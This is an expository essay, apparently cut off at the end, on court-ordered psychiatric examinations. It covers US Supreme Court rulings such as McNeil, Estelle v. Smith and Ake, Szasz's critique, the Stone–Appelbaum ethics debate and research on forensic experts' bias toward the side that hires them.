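A judge can order an examination of a defendant's fitness to stand trial even if neither side asks for one. In *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court described a Texas judge who did so in every case where the state sought the death penalty, because he did not want to take part in condemning someone whose competence was in doubt. Courts usually order a sanity examination because the defendant has chosen to argue that they were insane or could not form the intent the crime requires.

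Civil commitment lets a state confine people because they are ill and dangerous, without convicting them of a crime. Some states use it to hold sex offenders after their prison sentences end. The Supreme Court upheld a Kansas law of this kind in 1997, according to *Paraphilic disorders and sexual criminality* (2022), a review in *Current Psychiatry*.

One interview can provide evidence on several of these questions. A defendant who shows that he understands the charge may also describe the crime, and the doctor may use that description to judge whether he would reoffend.

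### The cost of refusing

A court can order a person to attend an examination, but it cannot make them talk. If they stay silent, the mildest consequence is that the examiner reports without an interview, using police files, hospital records and staff observations. Such a report may be worth little. The American Psychiatric Association told the U.S. Supreme Court in *Estelle* that an examination would be "meaningless" if the defendant was unwilling to cooperate verbally.

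An expert can sometimes still testify about a defendant who refuses to be examined. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Court allowed two psychiatrists to testify that a defendant would be dangerous, although neither had examined him. They answered the prosecutor's hypothetical questions, which were based on the evidence. A defendant who refuses an interview may therefore face much the same testimony without having had a chance to influence it.

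Under Rule 12.2 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a defendant must tell the prosecution in advance if they plan to rely on an insanity defence or to offer expert evidence about their mental condition. If the prosecution then asks for an examination, the court must order one in an insanity case and may order one in other cases. If the defendant does not submit to the examination, the court may exclude their expert evidence about their mental condition. The defendant can still testify and call other witnesses, but an insanity defence without an expert is usually weak.

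This penalty exists because the defendant raised the issue and can avoid the examination by giving up the expert evidence. The judge does not have to impose the penalty, and so can spare a defendant who refuses because of the illness they are trying to prove.

A court may also send someone to a hospital for observation. US federal law allows up to 30 days for a fitness examination, extendable by up to 15 days, and up to 45 days for a sanity examination, extendable by up to 30. This is not strictly a penalty for refusing, since courts can do the same to people who cooperate, but a person who says nothing can still be held for weeks.

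The most severe response is to confine the person until they cooperate, as Maryland did with Edward McNeil.

### Edward McNeil's six years

A Maryland court convicted McNeil of two assaults in 1966 and sentenced him to a maximum of five years. He had no criminal record and had denied both offences on the witness stand. Neither side had questioned his mental health, but the judge asked for a psychiatric evaluation before sentencing. A court doctor recommended a fuller evaluation at the Patuxent Institution, a state psychiatric facility, and the judge sent McNeil there instead of to prison. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McNeil v. Director, Patuxent Institution* (1972) describes what happened next.

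Maryland's Defective Delinquency Law allowed the state to hold a convicted person indefinitely if a court found them to be a "defective delinquent", someone whose persistent antisocial or criminal behaviour, combined with an intellectual deficiency or emotional imbalance, made them an actual danger to society. The person had a right to a hearing, with a lawyer and a jury, before the court decided. But the hearing could be held only after Patuxent's staff had reported, and the staff would not report on someone who refused to talk. The order that sent McNeil to Patuxent for examination required no hearing, only "reasonable cause to believe" that he might be a defective delinquent.

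McNeil refused to submit to examination at least 15 times. The staff questioned him about the assaults and about incidents as far back as his second year of high school, including the theft of milk and cookies from a cafeteria. Some of this questioning took place while he was appealing his conviction, and Maryland law gave him no immunity for what he might say.

If he had cooperated and the staff had cleared him, he would have finished his ordinary sentence with full credit for the time at Patuxent. If a court had instead found him to be a defective delinquent, an indefinite commitment would have replaced the sentence. He could then have asked a court to reconsider every three years, but might have stayed for life if treatment failed, according to an opinion in the companion U.S. Supreme Court case, *Murel v. Baltimore City Criminal Court*.

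McNeil avoided that finding by staying silent, but he also received no hearing and no treatment. Patuxent kept him after his five-year sentence expired. Its director testified that a person who refused to cooperate could remain there indefinitely without being classified. Patuxent was then holding about 20% of its inmates past the end of their sentences, though that figure presumably includes people whom courts had formally committed.

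Maryland argued that McNeil was at Patuxent only for observation, so he was not entitled to the safeguards of a full commitment. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this argument might have had some force if the stay had been brief, but McNeil had been there for six years, and the Court saw no reason to expect that he would ever be easier to examine. The statute limited observation to six months, although state courts had allowed more time for people who resisted.

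The state also blamed McNeil for the delay. It argued that he could have a hearing whenever he liked by talking to the psychiatrists, so his confinement resembled civil contempt, in which a court jails someone until they obey an order. The Court answered that contempt requires its own hearing, which McNeil had not been given. A judge would have to establish whether he was refusing wilfully or because he was ill, whether he was able to comply, and whether he had a constitutional right to stay silent.

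Maryland's last argument was that McNeil was probably a defective delinquent, because most people who refused to cooperate were. The Court thought this argument was self-defeating. If the staff could reach a conclusion from his silence and years of watching him, he had not prevented them from evaluating him. They could have submitted their report long before, and the hearing could have gone ahead.

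The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that Maryland had denied McNeil due process, and ordered his release. Because his sentence had expired, the state could no longer commit him as a defective delinquent. A week later, it sent another Patuxent case, *McKenzie v. Director, Patuxent Institution* (1972), back for reconsideration in light of McNeil's.

The Court ruled for McNeil on the narrow ground that a state could not treat an order for a short examination as authority for a long confinement. It did not decide whether he had a right to refuse the examination. Only Justice William O. Douglas, in a separate opinion, would have held that the Fifth Amendment protected his silence. The Court also did not forbid states to confine people to make them cooperate. A state might still be able to do so through contempt proceedings, after a proper hearing and within limits the Court did not define.

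### How long a state may hold someone

The Court relied on *Jackson v. Indiana*, which it had decided 12 days earlier. Indiana had charged Theon Jackson, a deaf man with a severe intellectual disability, with two robberies totaling nine dollars. Doctors found him unfit for trial and doubted he would ever become fit. The state committed him until he recovered, which probably meant for life.

The Court held that a state may hold an unfit defendant only for the reasonable time needed to find out whether he is likely to become fit in the foreseeable future. If he is unlikely to, the state must begin ordinary civil commitment proceedings or release him. In Jackson's case and McNeil's, the Court required the "nature and duration" of a commitment to bear a reasonable relation to its purpose. It did not set a number of days in either case, but the fewer safeguards a state provides at the start, the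 shorter the confinement must be.

Some other countries set a fixed limit on how long a court can hold a person for examination. In England, the Mental Health Act 1983 lets a court remand an accused person to hospital for a medical report for up to 28 days at a time and 12 weeks in all. In Germany, section 81 of the Code of Criminal Procedure lets a court send a defendant to a public psychiatric hospital for observation for up to six weeks in total. The court must first hear an expert and the defence lawyer, and find a strong suspicion that the defendant committed the offence. It may not order observation out of proportion to the seriousness of the case. An appeal suspends the order until a higher court has ruled.

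German courts also treat refusal differently. In October 2001, the Federal Constitutional Court held that a court may not order a defendant confined for observation when the examination depends on his cooperation and he refuses, because confinement could then produce useful findings only through forbidden methods of questioning or other pressure to talk. The court also ruled out constant observation meant to bring out aspects of the defendant's personality that he did not want to reveal.

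Maryland treated McNeil's silence as a reason to keep him confined, whereas under the German rule it would have been a reason not to detain him for observation at all. The comparison is imperfect, because section 81 applies to defendants whose guilt is still undecided, and McNeil had already been convicted. But the German rule shows that a legal system can compel psychiatric examinations without confining people until they talk.

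### When the state may use the answers

Ernest Smith and an accomplice robbed a Texas grocery store at gunpoint, and the accomplice shot a clerk dead. Smith's only previous conviction was for possessing marijuana. The trial judge had a psychiatrist, James Grigson, assess whether Smith was fit for trial. Grigson examined him in jail for about 90 minutes and found him fit. Nobody told Smith's lawyers that the examination would cover his future dangerousness, and they may not have known it was taking place.

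After the jury convicted Smith, the state called Grigson as its only witness at the sentencing hearing. He testified that Smith was a "very severe sociopath" who would commit similar crimes again and could not be changed by treatment. He based this largely on Smith's account of the robbery, and especially on Smith's failure to express regret when he described walking around the man who had been shot. The jury found that Smith would be a continuing threat to society and answered the two other questions before it against him, which made a death sentence mandatory under Texas law.

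The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the lower federal courts that the sentence could not stand. It did not object to the examination itself, and would have seen no Fifth Amendment problem if the state had used the findings only to decide whether Smith was fit to stand trial. But the state also used them against him at sentencing. Before it could do that, someone had to warn Smith that he could stay silent and that prosecutors might use his answers at sentencing. His lawyers also had to know the scope of the examination in advance so they could advise him whether to submit.

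The Court explained that if a defendant hears this warning and refuses to answer, the fitness examination may still go ahead, provided the results are used only to decide fitness. The state must then prove dangerousness in some other way. This is a use limit, a rule that what an examination reveals may be used only for the purpose for which it was compelled. It protects the defendant and may also help the court determine his fitness, because he has less reason to hold back if prosecutors cannot use his words to seek his execution.

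The justices agreed on the result, but three of them relied only on the failure to notify Smith's lawyers. One of the three, Justice William Rehnquist, doubted that the Fifth Amendment applied, since Grigson had testified about the examination only after Smith's conviction.

Rehnquist later wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allen v. Illinois* (1986), which gave people facing civil commitment much less protection. Illinois had charged Terry Allen with unlawful restraint and sexual assault, then asked a court to commit him as a sexually dangerous person. The court ordered two psychiatric examinations. It kept Allen's statements out of evidence but let both psychiatrists give opinions based on them, and found him sexually dangerous.

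By five votes to four, the justices rejected Allen's claim that he could refuse to answer. The majority considered the proceeding civil, because Illinois aimed to treat people like Allen and had to release them once they were no longer dangerous. The Illinois Supreme Court had already ruled that prosecutors could not use the compelled answers in a later criminal case, but the answers could still help the state confine him indefinitely.

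Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, thought this distinction artificial. Only a prosecutor could start the proceedings, and only against someone already charged with a crime. The person then went to a maximum-security institution run by the prison system. Stevens cited a man who had spent five years there after a charge that carried less than one year in prison. He warned that if the aim of treatment was enough to remove the privilege, a state could write a "dangerous person" law to match every part of its criminal code.

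The majority and the dissenters also disagreed about whether the state needed compelled answers. The majority thought it plausible that psychiatrists' conclusions would be less reliable if they could not question the person. Stevens replied that Illinois let people stay silent in its ordinary civil commitment proceedings, and that a state commission had found this did not seriously harm the aims of those proceedings. This is good evidence against a general need for compulsion, although people accused of sexual offences may have more to hide, and so may be harder to assess if they can stay silent.

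A defendant can also lose protection by bringing up his own mental state. In *Buchanan v. Kentucky* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a young man tried for his part in a murder. He argued that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, and his lawyer had a social worker read earlier psychological reports that supported this. The prosecutor then had her read part of a report written after his arrest, which described him as relaxed and in good contact with reality.

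Buchanan's lawyer and the prosecutor had jointly requested the examination behind that report to find out whether he needed hospital treatment. The Court allowed the prosecutor to use it because the state had no other way to answer the psychological evidence. The trial judge had removed a passage about Buchanan's fitness for trial, and the report did not describe anything he said about the crimes.

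In *Kansas v. Cheever* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to an examination the defendant had not requested. Scott Cheever had shot and killed a Kansas sheriff after smoking methamphetamine. When federal authorities prosecuted him, he gave notice that he would offer expert evidence about his intoxication, and the judge ordered a psychiatric examination under Rule 12.2. Michael Welner, a psychiatrist, interviewed him for about five and a half hours. The federal case ended without a verdict, and Kansas then tried him in state court.

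At the state trial, Cheever's expert testified that long-term drug use had damaged his brain and that he had been acutely intoxicated that morning. Kansas then called Welner, who said that Cheever had "made a choice to shoot". The justices unanimously found no Fifth Amendment violation. They reasoned that defendants who testify have to face cross-examination, and that a defendant should not be able to avoid it by having an expert speak for him. In their view, the state could answer that expert effectively only with one who had also examined him.

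The state may use such evidence only for a "limited rebuttal purpose", and the Court did not decide whether Welner's testimony went beyond that purpose. He had narrated the shooting at length as though he were Cheever, and Cheever complained that Welner had also hinted at a personality disorder. The risk is that once a defendant offers expert evidence on one point, the state's examiner will tell the jury everything else the interview revealed. The Court left states free to set stricter limits.

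Together, these decisions let the state use compelled answers to decide the question that prompted the examination, such as fitness for trial. Prosecutors may use them to prove guilt or obtain a death sentence only if the defendant knowingly agreed to that use or has offered psychiatric evidence of his own. If he has offered such evidence, they may use the answers only to rebut it. In civil commitment, the state may rely on the examination to confine the person, at least where the law keeps the answers out of later criminal cases.

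A use limit must also specify whether it covers only the person's words or everything that comes from them. In Allen's case, the trial judge excluded his words but admitted the psychiatrists' conclusions, which harmed Allen just as much. Rule 12.2 is stricter. Unless the defendant has put his mental condition in issue, it excludes his statements, any expert testimony based on them and any other evidence they lead to.

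### An expert for the defence

Limits on how the state can use its examiner's findings do not give the defendant an examiner of his own. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) shows why a defendant may need one. Glen Ake, charged with murdering a couple and wounding their two children, behaved so strangely in court that the judge ordered a psychiatric examination. Doctors at a state hospital found him unfit to stand trial. Six weeks later they declared him fit, as long as he kept taking an antipsychotic drug.

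Ake's only defence was insanity, but during his three months in the hospital nobody had assessed whether he had been sane at the time of the killings. He could not afford a psychiatrist, and the judge refused to provide one. The jury therefore heard no expert evidence about his sanity at that time. The state's psychiatrists did testify that he was dangerous, and the prosecutor relied on this to obtain a death sentence.

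The Court overturned the convictions. It weighed Ake's interest in an accurate verdict, the state's interest in not paying for an expert, and the risk of error without expert help. Many states were already paying for such help, so the Court rejected Oklahoma's objection that doing so would be a "staggering burden". It held that a state must give a defendant who cannot afford a psychiatrist access to one if he can show in advance that his sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial. In death-penalty cases, the same duty applies when the state presents psychiatric evidence of future dangerousness at sentencing. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed with the result but thought the decision applied only to death-penalty cases.

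This duty requires more than a further examination. In *McWilliams v. Dunn* (2017), the Court ruled five to four that the psychiatrist must also help the defence evaluate, prepare and present its case, according to the American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Duty to Provide Psychiatric Assistance to Capital Defendants* (2017).

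## Whom does a compelled psychiatric examination serve?

A defendant needs a psychiatrist of his own only if the state's examiner may not be on his side. Thomas Szasz, a professor of psychiatry at the State University of New York, argued that the state's examiner normally wasn't. His books *Law, Liberty, and Psychiatry* (1963) and *Psychiatric Justice* (1965) appeared years before the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in the cases of Edward McNeil, Ernest Smith and Glen Ake. Szasz thought that pretrial examinations mainly helped the prosecution, although they were usually defended as a way to spare sick people a trial they could not follow.

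### Szasz's argument

Szasz distrusted how officials presented the examination. A prosecutor who asks for one because the defendant seems ill claims to be acting for the defendant's good. In *On Legal Abuses of Psychiatry* (1966), a review of Szasz's second book, Volkman explains that a defendant who becomes a patient no longer appears to be the target of a prosecution and loses the formal protections he would have against an opponent.

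Defendants almost never asked for the examination that was meant to help them. A prosecutor or judge usually requested it, and in New York City the police could request one before an indictment. Volkman points out that it is hard to imagine a prosecutor insisting that a defendant was too physically ill to stand trial when the defendant objected.

The examiner also worked for the state. The examination lacked the confidentiality of an ordinary medical consultation, so prosecutors could use what the examiner learned about the alleged crime. A poor defendant could get a free lawyer, but not a free psychiatrist from outside the government.

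Finally, the examination could deprive the defendant of a trial and of his liberty. According to Batchelder's *Book Review* (1970), a typical statute of the time allowed up to sixty days in a mental institution for the examination. If the psychiatrists found the defendant unfit to stand trial, the state could commit him indefinitely without ever proving the charge. This could happen even for a minor offence, and the defendant could not avoid it by pleading guilty. Szasz compared a trial to a game that the prosecutor could win by having his opponent declared incompetent to play.

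One of his examples was Louis Perroni, who ran a filling station in Syracuse, New York. In 1955, police arrested him after he fired a rifle to scare off men working for property developers who wanted the site. Psychiatrists found him unfit to stand trial, and the state committed him without one. In their testimony, they called him "negativistic", meaning that he did not react as they would expect. On his lawyer's advice, he had refused to answer some of their questions about the alleged crime. According to Batchelder, the psychiatrist could not remember which questions these were, or even what kind.

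Careful defence lawyers often advise clients not to discuss the charge before trial, so the psychiatrists had treated a sensible legal precaution as a symptom. If Perroni had talked, he would have risked giving the prosecution evidence.

Perroni's case shows that the system allowed this to happen, but not how often it did. *Psychiatric Justice* contains four case histories, according to its Syracuse University Press page, and Szasz chose them to illustrate his argument.

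Szasz accepted that some people could not stand trial. He wanted courts to ask only whether a defendant could understand the charges and contribute to his defence. Kirkus Reviews quotes him as calling this test "functional" and not "mentalistic". He thought lawyers were better placed than psychiatrists to apply it, because they know what a defence requires. If the defendant failed, he thought the court should postpone the trial, as it would for someone with a serious physical illness.

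Courts already asked much the same question about a defendant's fitness to stand trial. Szasz disagreed with them about who should answer it and what should happen to a defendant found unfit.

### Does the argument depend on mental illness being a myth?

Szasz is best known for claiming that mental illness does not exist. In his view, people use the word "illness" as a metaphor for behaviour they find strange or wrong, then forget that it is a metaphor and call a doctor. Weinberg and Vatz (1978) defend this view in *Law, Language, and Forensic Psychiatry*, arguing that chest pain may point to heart disease, whereas the "symptom" in mental illness points to nothing beyond itself.

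In *Law, Liberty and Psychiatry*, a 1964 review for the *Yale Law Journal*, a British psychiatrist attacked the claim. He thought Szasz had ignored evidence that brain disturbances can cause delusions and hallucinations, and had wrongly assumed that a disorder must be either physical or mental. But he also wrote that much of what Szasz said about liberty, and about the errors of psychiatry and the law in particular cases, remained true.

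This concession matters because the argument about compelled examinations does not need the claim about illness. A severely ill person can still have an examiner who works for his opponent. Szasz had described the conflict without relying on that claim in *Hospital Refusal to Release Mental Patient* (Szasz, 1960). He wrote that a hospital psychiatrist had to treat the patient and also protect society from the patient. When two interests conflict, one person should not represent both, because he may quietly neglect one. The neglected party is then worse off than someone with no representative, since officials can say that he already has one.

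### Can the examination help the person examined?

One reply to Szasz is that an unfit defendant cannot have a fair trial. For example, a defendant who thinks his lawyer is part of a plot may withhold the facts that would clear him. Trying him anyway would respect his right to a trial in name only.

Karen Franklin's *Ralph Tortorici* describes such a trial. Tortorici was psychotic when he took hostages at the State University of New York in 1994 and injured a fellow student. After he was treated, the court accepted him as fit for trial, although he was still highly delusional. During jury selection, the prosecutor hired an expert to assess whether he had been sane at the time of the crime. The expert warned that Tortorici was not fit for trial, but the trial went ahead and the jury convicted him.

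Tortorici's case is a problem for Szasz because leaving the decision to lawyers and a judge did not protect him, and the warning came from the prosecution's own expert. Volkman would let the defendant and his lawyer raise the question of fitness, since a finding of unfitness brings the defendant no advantage. But a defendant who does not believe he is ill may forbid his lawyer to raise it, and the lawyer then has to disobey his client or take part in an unfair trial.

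Other defendants gain a defence from an examination. Ake's case supports both sides, because psychiatric evidence could have helped him, but the court-ordered examination did not answer the question he needed answered.

Szasz saw little benefit in a successful insanity defence. He argued that officials pressed defendants who were fit for trial to plead insanity. An insanity acquittal usually led to indefinite confinement, and Weinberg and Vatz note that defendants therefore traditionally raised the defence only to avoid execution.

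Even escaping execution did not benefit everyone. Jim Cooper shot his former fiancée nine times, saying he wanted the state to execute him. A court spared him because he was of unsound mind, and he hanged himself in his cell. In Szasz's view, the state had promised to kill Cooper, broken its promise and left him to kill himself. Most people would say a court should not execute a man of unsound mind merely because he wants to die.

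This disagreement depends on what counts as a person's interest. Szasz thought we should start from what people say they want, whether or not they are ill. On that view, help that someone refuses can hardly count as a benefit, so it is almost true by definition that a compelled examination does not serve him. The opposite view, that doctors know what is good for him, would let the state describe almost any confinement as help.

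A middle course is to ask people afterwards. Some of Szasz's critics argued that patients were later grateful for treatment they had resisted. Their gratitude would be better evidence than a doctor's assurance, but patients who are still confined have a reason to express it whether or not they feel it. Kenneth Donaldson, who spent fifteen years in a mental institution, said his disease had mainly been his refusal to admit he was ill.

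Whether the person gains also depends on what happens after the examination. Volkman described hospitals for the criminally insane in 1966 as understaffed and little better than prisons. *Kesselbrenner v. Anonymous* (Gellinoff, 1973) concerned a man whom New York State had indicted for murder in 1948, found unfit for trial, and kept in state hospitals ever since. After 25 years, it would be hard to argue that the examination had only postponed his trial.

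The Supreme Court had limited such confinement the year before, in *Jackson v. Indiana*, but some defendants can still fall outside that limit. *Limitations of Constitutional Protections in Jackson v. Indiana* uses an Oregon murder case to show how. Murder has no statute of limitations, so a state may never have to drop the charge. A defendant can therefore remain in custody indefinitely when they are unlikely to become fit for trial and examiners only sometimes find them dangerous enough for civil commitment.

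### Protection as a separate reason

The state can also answer Szasz without claiming to help the person examined. If someone is likely to kill, other people have an interest in finding out, whether or not the examination helps him. Doctors can justify quarantine similarly, since it is meant to protect people who are not yet infected.

Szasz rejected this reason too. He thought that confining people to prevent future crimes was wrong in principle, whatever name the state gave it. He also objected to how courts applied it. In a case from the 1930s, Paul Barry had killed someone, and a jury had acquitted him as insane. When he sought release from St. Elizabeth's Hospital in Washington, D.C., the court presumed that he was still insane and required him to show with reasonable certainty that he would be safe. Szasz asked how anyone could prove what he would not do in the future.

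The same hospital received DeMarcos in 1939, when he was 71 and serving a life sentence in Canada for manslaughter. It diagnosed "true paranoia". A judge discharged him on his fifth petition for release, but an appeals court ordered his arrest, holding that courts should presume the hospital staff to be competent and their opinion correct. An official commission then examined him twice and agreed with the hospital. On his eighth petition, in 1946, a court released him against the advice of every psychiatrist involved. He went to Tennessee and reportedly became a schoolteacher.

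A historian of the hospital called DeMarcos the exception that proved the rule. Szasz replied that there was no evidence for such a rule. He claimed only that psychiatrists mostly did not know who could leave safely, not that everyone who wanted to leave could. The case of one harmless old man doesn't show whether psychiatrists were right in general, and DeMarcos may have been less dangerous at 78 than at 71.

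The need to protect others is still the best reply to Szasz, because it does not rest on a doubtful claim about the examined person's own good. But anyone who gives this reply accepts his point about who benefits. If the state examines someone to protect others, it is acting for those others, and it should give the person examined the safeguards that people normally have against an opponent. The examination protects the public only to the extent that it can identify dangerous people.

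### How much of Szasz's argument survives

Szasz was right that an examination does not help someone just because it is called help. In *Law, Liberty, and Psychiatry* (2004), D'Arcy finds utterly convincing Szasz's argument that courts should not presume commitment is in a person's best interests when a psychiatrist demands it. He agrees with Szasz on this even though he rejects much of the rest of his politics and thinks that leaving a troubled person to fend for himself in the labour market can be as bad as treating him like a child.

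Most people examined for fitness or civil commitment did not ask for the examination. This is less true of defendants who choose to plead insanity, although they may have little choice if the alternative is execution.

Szasz was partly right to describe the examiner as an agent of the state. The state often chooses the examiner, pays him and receives his report. But he does not always reach the conclusion the prosecutor wants, as Tortorici's case shows. A finding of fitness can also harm the person examined. When James Grigson found Ernest Smith fit, he cleared the way for a death sentence.

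The harms Szasz described were real, and the Supreme Court's rulings for McNeil, Smith and Ake later reduced several of them. The rulings support his complaints but weaken his case for removing psychiatrists from the process, because they show that courts can make an examination fairer without abolishing it. D'Arcy makes a similar objection to Szasz's attack on the insanity defence, arguing that when courts have misapplied a principle in several cases, that is a reason to apply it more carefully, not necessarily to give it up.

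### Alan Stone and the army sergeant

The psychiatrist Alan Stone conducted a compelled examination and regretted it. He told the story in 1980 as president of the American Psychiatric Association. Scherer (2016) gives the details in *Healer, Witness, or Double Agent?*

The US Army had accused a Black supply sergeant of stealing large quantities of goods, many of which were useless to him. A civilian psychiatrist was ready to testify that he had kleptomania, a disorder that causes irresistible urges to steal. The army was unhappy with this opinion and sent the sergeant to one of its own hospitals, where Stone then worked. Stone repeatedly warned the sergeant that anything he said could be used against him at his court-martial.

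The sergeant talked anyway, for more than ten hours over three weeks. He had been unable to find suitable work after college, and in the army he had faced racial discrimination and taken orders from white superiors less educated than he was. Stone concluded that the sergeant stole because he felt the world owed him something, which was not a mental illness. Stone testified, and the court-martial convicted the sergeant and took away his pension.

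Stone came to feel that he had betrayed the sergeant. He had used a therapist's skills to win the man's trust, then used what he learned to help convict him. He called himself a "double agent". This is a clear example of the dual role, because the conversation that seemed to offer the sergeant understanding also gave the army its evidence.

By 1984, Stone doubted whether forensic psychiatry could be ethical at all. He thought psychiatrists might have nothing true to tell a court about moral responsibility. They might bend the truth out of sympathy to help the defendant, or deceive the defendant to help the court. Fees and publicity might also tempt them to say what one side wanted. Doctors treating patients face conflicts too, but they know they should relieve suffering and avoid doing harm. Stone could find no comparable rule for doctors working for a court.

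Stone considered several standards for psychiatrists who testify. One was to apply the same judgement in court as in ordinary practice, but he thought every psychiatrist believed his own judgement to be good, just as all 280 students he had once surveyed rated their sense of humour as very good. Another was to say only what science could establish, which he thought would leave psychiatrists with nothing to say. Nor could experts excuse themselves as open partisans, like lawyers, because they swear to tell the whole truth and nobody tells the jury that they have taken a side.

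That left honesty, which Stone tested using Grigson's example. In death-penalty cases, Grigson would testify with great conviction that a defendant he had never examined was a dangerous sociopath. Stone assumed that Grigson believed what he said, and concluded that no neutral principle made his testimony unethical. Grigson testified by answering hypothetical questions, which avoided the problem with the sergeant because a defendant he had never met could not mistake him for a helper, but it also meant the defendant had no chance to correct him.

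### When the state is plainly the beneficiary

Stone also doubted that a doctor could safely put the good of society above the good of the person in front of him. His example was the Soviet Union, where psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents as mentally ill and the state confined them in hospitals. Stone wrote that Soviet forensic psychiatrists, when challenged, would soon argue that the revolution was the greatest good for the greatest number.

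In 1969, psychiatrists in Tashkent examined Pyotr Grigorenko, a Soviet general who had publicly criticised the government, and found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, whose psychiatrists declared him ill, and the state held him until 1974. He later moved to the United States, where psychiatrists examined him at his own request and found no mental illness.

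Grigorenko had two official examinations by qualified doctors, and the state acted on the one that suited it. The government got rid of a critic without answering his criticisms at a trial. His case shows that an appeal to the public good is not enough to justify a compelled examination, and that someone independent of the state must be able to reject the examiner's conclusion. American examinations did not necessarily work the same way, because defendants could challenge the evidence in open court and sometimes won.

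### Appelbaum's answer

Paul Appelbaum, another psychiatrist, answered Stone in papers published in 1990 and 1997. He argued that Stone was applying the wrong rules, because a forensic examiner works to help a court reach a just decision and is not the person's doctor. The doctor's duty to act for the patient's benefit therefore does not apply. The examiner has two other duties, which Appelbaum called truth-telling and respect for persons.

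Truth-telling means giving an honest opinion and being open about its limits. Respect for persons means telling the person what the examination is for and that what he says may not remain confidential. On this view, Stone's testimony against the sergeant would have been wrong if Stone had misled the sergeant about his purpose or the court about his findings, but the harm it did to the sergeant did not by itself make it wrong.

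Scherer objects that these duties add little, since every witness already swears to tell the truth and everyone should treat other people with respect. But an oath mainly forbids lying, and a witness can overstate his certainty without lying. A duty to disclose the limits of one's knowledge requires more, and it offers an answer to Stone's question about Grigson. Even if Grigson was sincere, he should have told the jury how uncertain such predictions were.

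Scherer's other objection is harder to meet. Appelbaum's argument depends on a clear distinction between examination and treatment, but the two can blur. Sometimes the examiner is already treating the person. Even when he isn't, he may come to seem like a therapist if he is sympathetic, as Stone did.

Others have defended the profession against Stone. Morse (2008), in *The Ethics of Forensic Practice*, calls Stone's bleak picture vastly overstated. Morse argues that the law explains behaviour in everyday terms and that psychiatrists can give useful evidence if they understand this and stay within proper limits. *Mapping a Changing Landscape in the Ethics of Forensic Psychiatry* asks whether Stone confused the misconduct of some psychiatrists with the ethics of the whole field.

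Psychiatrists disagree about how many forensic psychiatrists accept Appelbaum's view. Scherer cites one review of the debate that says they "are all Appelbaumians" and another paper that says his view has not gained wide support among them.

### What a warning can and cannot do

Appelbaum's position makes the warning essential, because the person has to know that the examiner is not their doctor before deciding what to say. The American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law (AAPL), the main American association of forensic psychiatrists, expects examiners to explain whom they are working for, what they will do with the information and that they are not the person's doctor. In its *Ethical Guidelines for the Practice of Forensic Psychiatry*, AAPL also recognises that someone may start to think of the examiner as a therapist despite the warning, and asks examiners to watch for this.

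Many examiners do not record having given the warning. Scherer cites a study of fitness reports submitted to courts in Hawaii, which found that only 24% contained a complete statement that the examiner had explained the limits of confidentiality, and that 66% did not document the required notice. Some examiners may have given the warning without writing it down, but a court could not tell from the report.

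The sergeant's case shows that even a proper warning may fail. Stone warned him several times, but the sergeant still revealed enough to convict himself. Stone thought telling people about the dual role was necessary but not enough, because a skilled interviewer can make them forget it.

Scherer therefore suggests borrowing from the rules for lawyers. A client can agree in advance to a lawyer's conflict of interest, but the agreement may become invalid if the client did not understand it or if circumstances change. Similarly, a court would ask whether the examiner's conduct had led the person to reasonably believe that the examiner was acting as their doctor. If so, the earlier warning would no longer be enough, and the examiner could have the duties of a doctor.

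This would protect people like the sergeant better than a form signed at the start. It would also give examiners a reason to be less friendly. A less friendly interview might mislead people less about its purpose, but it could also yield less information and be harder on someone who is frightened or ill.

### Do experts favour the side that hires them?

An examiner can properly warn the person he examines, believe everything in his report and still favour his employer without noticing. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this with practising experts.

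*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which researchers offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the tests used to assess sexually violent offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do some paid consulting. The published analysis covers 108 of them. Each reviewed the same four files from real cases, but the researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

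The experts scored every offender on two widely used instruments. One, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions. The other, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, also requires judgements about personality, including whether the offender lacks remorse.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference that large would mean the average prosecution expert rated the offender as riskier than about 80% of the defence experts did. The bias was much greater on the more subjective instrument, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. Grigson had also made a subjective judgement when he drew conclusions from Smith's apparent lack of remorse.

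In real cases, opposing experts may disagree because each lawyer has looked for someone sympathetic. Here the researchers assigned each expert to a side, so the difference in scores is good evidence that believing one has been hired by a side can itself change the result. The gap could be wider in practice, because lawyers choose their experts. It could also be narrower, because experts might score more carefully if they had to defend their scores under cross-examination.

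The experiment has other limits. It covered only sexual offenders, and the experts worked from files without meeting the offenders. It had no neutral group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the prosecution experts scored too high, the defence experts too low, or both. The results are averages, so some experts may not have been biased.

Other research is consistent with the experiment's finding but does not replicate it. A draft of AAPL's *Guideline* on forensic assessment cites a study in which opposing experts often disagreed even about whether a person had any mental disorder. Murrie compared his results with evidence of bias in fingerprint and DNA analysis, according to UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*.

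These findings complicate both Appelbaum's answer and Szasz's remedy. Appelbaum asked examiners to be truthful, but they may sincerely believe a biased score. Szasz wanted the person examined to have psychiatric help as strong as the state's, but a court that follows his advice may hear two biased opinions. Hearing both is still better than hearing only the state's, because each expert can expose the other's weak points. However, a jury cannot assume that the truth lies halfway between them.

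A court could instead appoint one expert who works for neither side. Murrie and colleagues did not test such experts, so the result may not apply to them. Szasz would probably have answered that an expert whom the state appoints and pays is on the state's side.

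## How well have psychiatric examinations predicted danger?

Psychiatric predictions of danger are hard to check because states usually detain the people whom examiners call dangerous, so nobody learns what those people would have done if free. Some of the best evidence comes from cases in which a court released them anyway.

### The Baxstrom patients

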